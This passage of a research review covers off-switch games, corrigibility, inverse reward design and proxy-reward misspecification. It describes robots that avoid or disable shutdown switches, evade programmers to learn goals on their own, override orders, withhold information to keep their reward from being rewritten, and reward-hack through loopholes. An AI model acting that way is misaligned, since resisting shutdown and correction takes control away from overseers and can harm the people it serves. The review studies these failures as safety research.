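In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the features H cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but eventually earned as much as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

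They also proposed a way for R to check its model. R obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and, for each one, calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever seen. R picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far, so with a good model it should nearly always obey a single order. If it often would not have obeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, R did better with this check when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

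The check cannot catch every mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action forever.

Carey's main example is a programming error. R can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One time in ten, a sign error changes the risky option's value to 2 + 52θ in R's copy of the reward. The faulty R values the risky option at either 2 or 54, so it always prefers that option, whatever it learns about θ. An off switch does not stop it from taking the risky option if R decides for itself whether to obey the switch. In 5 per cent of games, the faulty R takes the risky option when θ is 1, and H loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than H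 can gain in the other games.

If engineers hard-wire R to stop on command, H can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe option and stopping any robot that disobeys. But the faulty R will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could check separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. Removing that incentive is the hard part, and Soares and colleagues had failed to do it. Carey tried a simple form of indifference and found that R would still avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

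The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described the disagreement as a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues and Carey agree on more than this suggests, since Milli and colleagues wanted robots to use their own judgement eventually but to err on the side of obedience for now. Carey also argued that an off switch is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being right.

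### When R has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their game, which is that R can learn about U_a only by letting H decide. If R had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then choose for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, from about 2017, develops this into a general objection that a robot that expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Suppose R knows that one of three goals is right and begins to pursue the first. It sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that the right goal is the second or the third. In numbers invented for this report, a compromise between those two is worth 4, and letting people pursue the right goal without R is worth 6. If those were its only options, R should accept shutdown. But R could also evade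 the programmers, study them until it knows which goal is right, and pursue that goal better than they could, which is worth 10.

If R finds the right goal, H benefits too. The danger is that R's way of learning will make it very confident in a wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so asking people questions will never lead it to give up the paperclips.

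Arbital considers making R believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching people. But R defers only because it thinks that people's actions reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn from them. Arbital also concedes that R would not need to be corrigible if designers could write down a starting belief that reliably led to people's real values. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write one. Milli and colleagues' results favour a very broad starting belief, while Carey replies that nobody can compute with one broad enough to cover everything that might matter.

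### When each side sees only part of the situation

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL robot will shut down when it should. The robot must be able to work out the human's values from what it has observed, and to carry out the shutdown. The human must not ask for shutdown needlessly. The robot must also know everything the human has observed, which is a demanding requirement for any robot.

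Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other does not. In their example, H wants to delete some files, and only H knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. R has a piece of code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only R knows which. Running it has these values:

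| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits, H's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair then earns 1 on average. They can earn an average of 1.75, the most possible, if R runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which could crash the computer. So even a perfectly rational H is better off with a robot that sometimes bypasses the switch.

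Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always defer without loss if the human already knows everything relevant that the robot has seen. If the robot knows everything relevant that the human has seen, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information never lowers the pair's best result, but it can make the robot defer less. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can also make the robot defer less. If one of them can pass on everything it has seen, the other can make the decision alone without loss.

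In the file example, bypassing the switch serves H. But H cannot see what R sees, so H cannot easily tell this robot from a faulty one that bypasses the switch for a bad reason.

### Replies from 2025

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the original theorem relies on implausibly strong assumptions. In an example adapted from Russell, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. But people often mislead others about what they want, and sometimes mislead themselves. If Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability ε, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε passes about 1.2 per cent.

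Rob would still be happy to hear Alice's answer, since he could ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened deferring to gathering free information, which never hurts an ideal reasoner. Neth points out that deferring also means giving up the option to overrule the answer.

Rob's choice not to ask could be defended as right given his beliefs, but Neth answers that this makes everything depend on Rob's starting beliefs, which are presumably as hard to get right as the reward function they were meant to replace. It may therefore be worth making Rob always ask. If ε is 2 per cent, asking is worth 39.68, so by Rob's own estimate this rule leaves Alice only 0.32 worse off. That is a small loss in return for protection against Rob being badly wrong, although the rule needs the kind of reliable override that Carey wanted.

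Neth also doubts that real systems would always value information. Designers may want an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. An agent can also rationally avoid evidence if it is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of the original result in a setting closer to machine learning, where H signals their preferences and R estimates H's utilities from those signals. R never disables the switch if H is fully rational. Otherwise, R must be uncertain about H's utilities to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

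Other recent work looks for a remedy in the structure of R's preferences. Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few harmless-looking conditions will, in many situations, interfere with its shutdown button, either by blocking a press or by bringing one about, even at some cost to its other goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty of the off-switch game but argues that two additions are needed. With incomplete preferences, R can neither rank two options nor consider them equally good. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, so R could, for example, put obeying the switch ahead of any amount of coffee.

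## Inverse reward design and incomplete contracts, 2017 to 2020

In the models described so far, R learns about H's goal from H's actions and orders. Engineers usually communicate a goal by writing a reward function, watching what the robot does, and adjusting the function until the behaviour looks right. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that R should treat the finished function as evidence about H's goal too. Inverse reward design (IRD) means inferring the true reward from this proxy reward function and the environment in which H tested it.

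### What a proxy reveals

Suppose H wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. H writes a reward function for this and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava. The function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. But H had no reason to think about lava because the test maps had none, so the missing penalty is not evidence that H considers lava harmless.

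IRD assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

Here β measures how reliably H designs rewards. Bayes' rule then gives R's belief about the true reward:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is what R believed before it saw the proxy.

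As an invented example, suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass shortcut. H can write a proxy that sends R along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and writes the first. With the same values and β as in the earlier latte example, R's probability that H dislikes grass rises from 50 to 88 per cent. Suppose R also thought a lava cell equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. No route in training crosses lava, so all three values fit H's proxy equally well and each stays at a probability of one third.

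Turning these proportions into probabilities is hard because R has to compare the proxy with every other proxy H could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares the proxy with only a random sample of alternatives. The other computes how the proxy would make R behave in training, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL. The better R assumes H is at designing rewards, the larger β is.

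If the proxy is only evidence, H could supply another kind instead. Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that proxies have an advantage, because whatever behaviour maximises a proxy is, by definition, best for at least one goal. Orders don't always meet that condition. A robot that infers goals will follow an order only if some goal in its model makes the ordered action the best one, which is why the robot in the earlier example refused to serve a medium latte. A person controlling a robot arm motor by motor would constantly give orders that no goal explains.

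### Why R plans for the worst

Uncertainty about lava does not by itself keep R from crossing it. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as neutral, just as a literal robot would. If crossing one lava cell saves three steps with a reward of −1 each, R crosses it. Uncertainty helped in the off-switch game because R could leave the decision to H, but here R has nobody to ask.

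Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had R sample reward functions from its belief and choose the path that did best under the worst of them. In the example, crossing the lava now scores 3 − 10 = −7 relative to going round, so R goes round.

Worst-case planning depends on where each reward function puts its zero. Suppose one candidate reward scores two routes 10 and 8, and another scores them 1 and 2. The worst scores are 1 and 2, so R takes the second route. Subtracting 10 from both of the first candidate's scores leaves its preference unchanged, but the worst scores become 0 and −2, and R takes the first route. R therefore needs a common reference point for the candidates. Using the starting position makes R inclined to stay put when it is unsure. Using R's average experience in training makes it look for a path like the ones it took there. This worked best in the experiments, probably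 because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

### Lavaland

The experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot using IRD with one that maximised the proxy literally, measuring the share of runs in which each touched lava.

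In the two simpler versions, R had a separate signal for each type of terrain. One version tested for side effects, using a proxy whose weight on lava had made no difference in training. The other tested for reward hacking, which means scoring well through a loophole. R had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one gave lava the same reading as the target and the other gave it the same reading as grass. If R followed a proxy based on the first sensor, it could mistake lava for the target. IRD accounted for the fact that a reward based on the second sensor would have fitted the training maps just as well, so R went to the target indicated by both sensors. IRD reliably reduced both side effects and reward hacking.

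In the two harder versions, R received no lava signal, only 50 numbers per cell that varied with the terrain. When the designer fitted a proxy directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of safe terrain, the results followed much the same pattern. All the methods did much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target. IRD's inference was also harder, because it had to use a reward on the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned from the labels.

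Whether a robot touches lava is a narrow measure, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the related problem that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expected the robot to do better if it asked the human about whatever it was unsure of.

Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the true reward, or something close to it, is among R's candidates. If R saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would describe what H wants. And the model treats designers' mistakes as random, but people may make the same mistake repeatedly.

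The designers in Lavaland were all simulated. Later work with Ratner and Dragan tested a version of IRD with real people, who wrote a separate proxy for each environment. The robot multiplies the probabilities of all the proxies to get a single belief about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell reports that in a study of 30 people and five grid maps, participants rated this method 5.49 out of 7 for speed and ease of use, against 2.35 for writing one reward that worked on every map. With separate proxies, they also finished faster and produced rewards that worked better on new maps. A study of 60 people programming a simulated robot arm had similar results.

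Weighted sums have since become more relevant to practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that many modern reward models, which score a language model's answers, are a single linear layer on top of a pre-trained language model. The paper studies systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score, and it assumes that the scores go wrong only on features the training data did not cover. This is the lava problem again, and the paper proposes the same remedy, pessimism about unfamiliar cases. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible proxies. IRD infers its candidates from the designer's choice, whereas this method includes any proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward.

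### Gaps in contracts and rewards

IRD starts from a flawed proxy that someone has already written. In a 2018 paper, Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, used the economics and law of contracts to explain why people will keep writing flawed proxies.

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts don't. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the usual reasons for such gaps with reasons why rewards have them:

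| Contracts | Rewards |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything | Designers cannot foresee every side effect |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Further engineering costs too much |
| Courts cannot verify some facts | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |

People sometimes leave gaps in a contract for strategic reasons, such as to avoid revealing something by raising a subject. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that these explanations apply less obviously to a machine, which does not bargain with its designer over its reward. Conflict can still develop later, once a system is pursuing a reward that differs from what the human wants. Each side may then gain at the other's expense, and an advanced system that expected the human to rewrite its reward might withhold information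 to prevent it.

Economists have found that rewarding what is easy to measure can damage what is not. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. If a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, they may invent faults. Economists have also shown that it can be better to weaken or drop the measurable incentive, even when it improves the result it rewards. Engineers may likewise need to give a self-driving car a smaller reward for speed, because they can measure speed easily but can barely measure consideration for other drivers.

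The paper's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A human mover with an equally incomplete contract walks around it. A mover who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably feel guilty. Law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and both parties know this when they sign.

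Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and to count that against an action, rather than follow a programmed rule about vases. The boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, in which case nobody would care about a broken vase, or the vase might be sacred to the patients. In the other Berkeley models, by contrast, R learns the preferences of one person. The idea is a research proposal, without a model or an experiment. Designers would still face the familiar problem of making the system care about the prediction, whereas a human mover already has reasons to care.

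In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the limits of such comparisons. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that research on principals and agents gives little support to fears of enormous losses from delegating to AI. Carlier and Davidson replied that in some of these scenarios the largest losses fall outside the principal-agent relationship, so the research cannot be used to judge whether they are likely. Economists' models also tend to assume enforceable contracts and agents who work for pay, and they seldom include an agent much more capable than its principal.

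*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a conflict between principal and agent even where the principal has stated the reward correctly. The agent has a limited budget, and its task ends when the budget runs out. One example is an AI assistant whose user will leave if dissatisfied. After that, the assistant has nothing more to lose, but the user may still have to live with the damage. If a bold answer has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 100, and the user leaves after the first 5 of the loss, the assistant's expected gain is 2.5, while the user's expected loss is 45.

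### When a proxy leaves something out

The contracts paper argues that rewards will have gaps but does not calculate how much harm they do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) calculates this for a world with L attributes that H values. H's utility U rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point R can increase one attribute only by reducing another. R's proxy covers only J of the L attributes, and R keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

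Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. U is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at 6 each, which makes U 16. Suppose also that R treats the attributes in each pair alike. R increases revenue and engagement, first with spare resources and then with resources taken from diversity and well-being. U rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. R continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, and U falls to 14.1.

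If R settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because R could otherwise take a little more from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that utility falls below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that resources allow and that give H at least that much is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
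- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

The result holds for any fixed proxy that omits an attribute and for any optimisation method. According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the reviewers were mostly positive but questioned how the results applied to current systems and found the conditions hard to interpret.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), disputes the conditions. In his example, H values happiness x and beauty y equally, resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If both start at 3, utility is 6. If beauty cannot fall below 0, R lowers it to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so utility falls to about 4.25. If the minimum for beauty were −100, happiness would rise only to about 4.32 and utility would fall to about −96. The size of the loss therefore depends almost entirely on how low beauty can go. If both start at 2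 and the minimum for beauty is 0, R raises utility slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. There may be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm if there is. He proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves H worse off than at the start. A university department that rewards the number of papers probably meets this condition, if no number of papers could make up for a complete lack of significance. The conclusion is weaker than the original because the harm may be limited, but it applies to more cases.

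### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies. In the first, R keeps every attribute outside the proxy constant, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain for H. This is difficult because R has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to let H replace the proxy or switch R off at regular intervals. This doesn't help if R might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, because H's safest choice is then to switch R off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that R wastes nothing. H should then choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resources spent. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s), which is 0.25 for those that start at 2 and about 0.08 for those that start at 6. H should include the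 first pair in the proxy until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop R. In general, this guarantees improvement as long as R changes the world slowly enough for H to keep up, but progress may stop short of the best state. H can reach the best state by combining the remedies, repeatedly having R trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one while everything else stays fixed.

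Neth replies that H would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and an H who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule: stop when things start getting worse. H would need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to judge if harm takes time to appear or has other causes. Like the second remedy, the rule also requires R to let H stop it.

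*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the 2020 paper among several on limiting how hard a system optimises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for stopping early. It shows that, in systems with a single setting for how strongly they pursue a proxy, the true reward changes direction at most once as that setting increases, under quite general conditions. If the true reward rises and then starts to fall, increasing the setting further will never make it rise again. The theorem assumes that the true reward has upper and lower limits, so it covers cases that the compactness condition excludes. However, designers still need a way to measure the true reward separately from the proxy to find the turning point.
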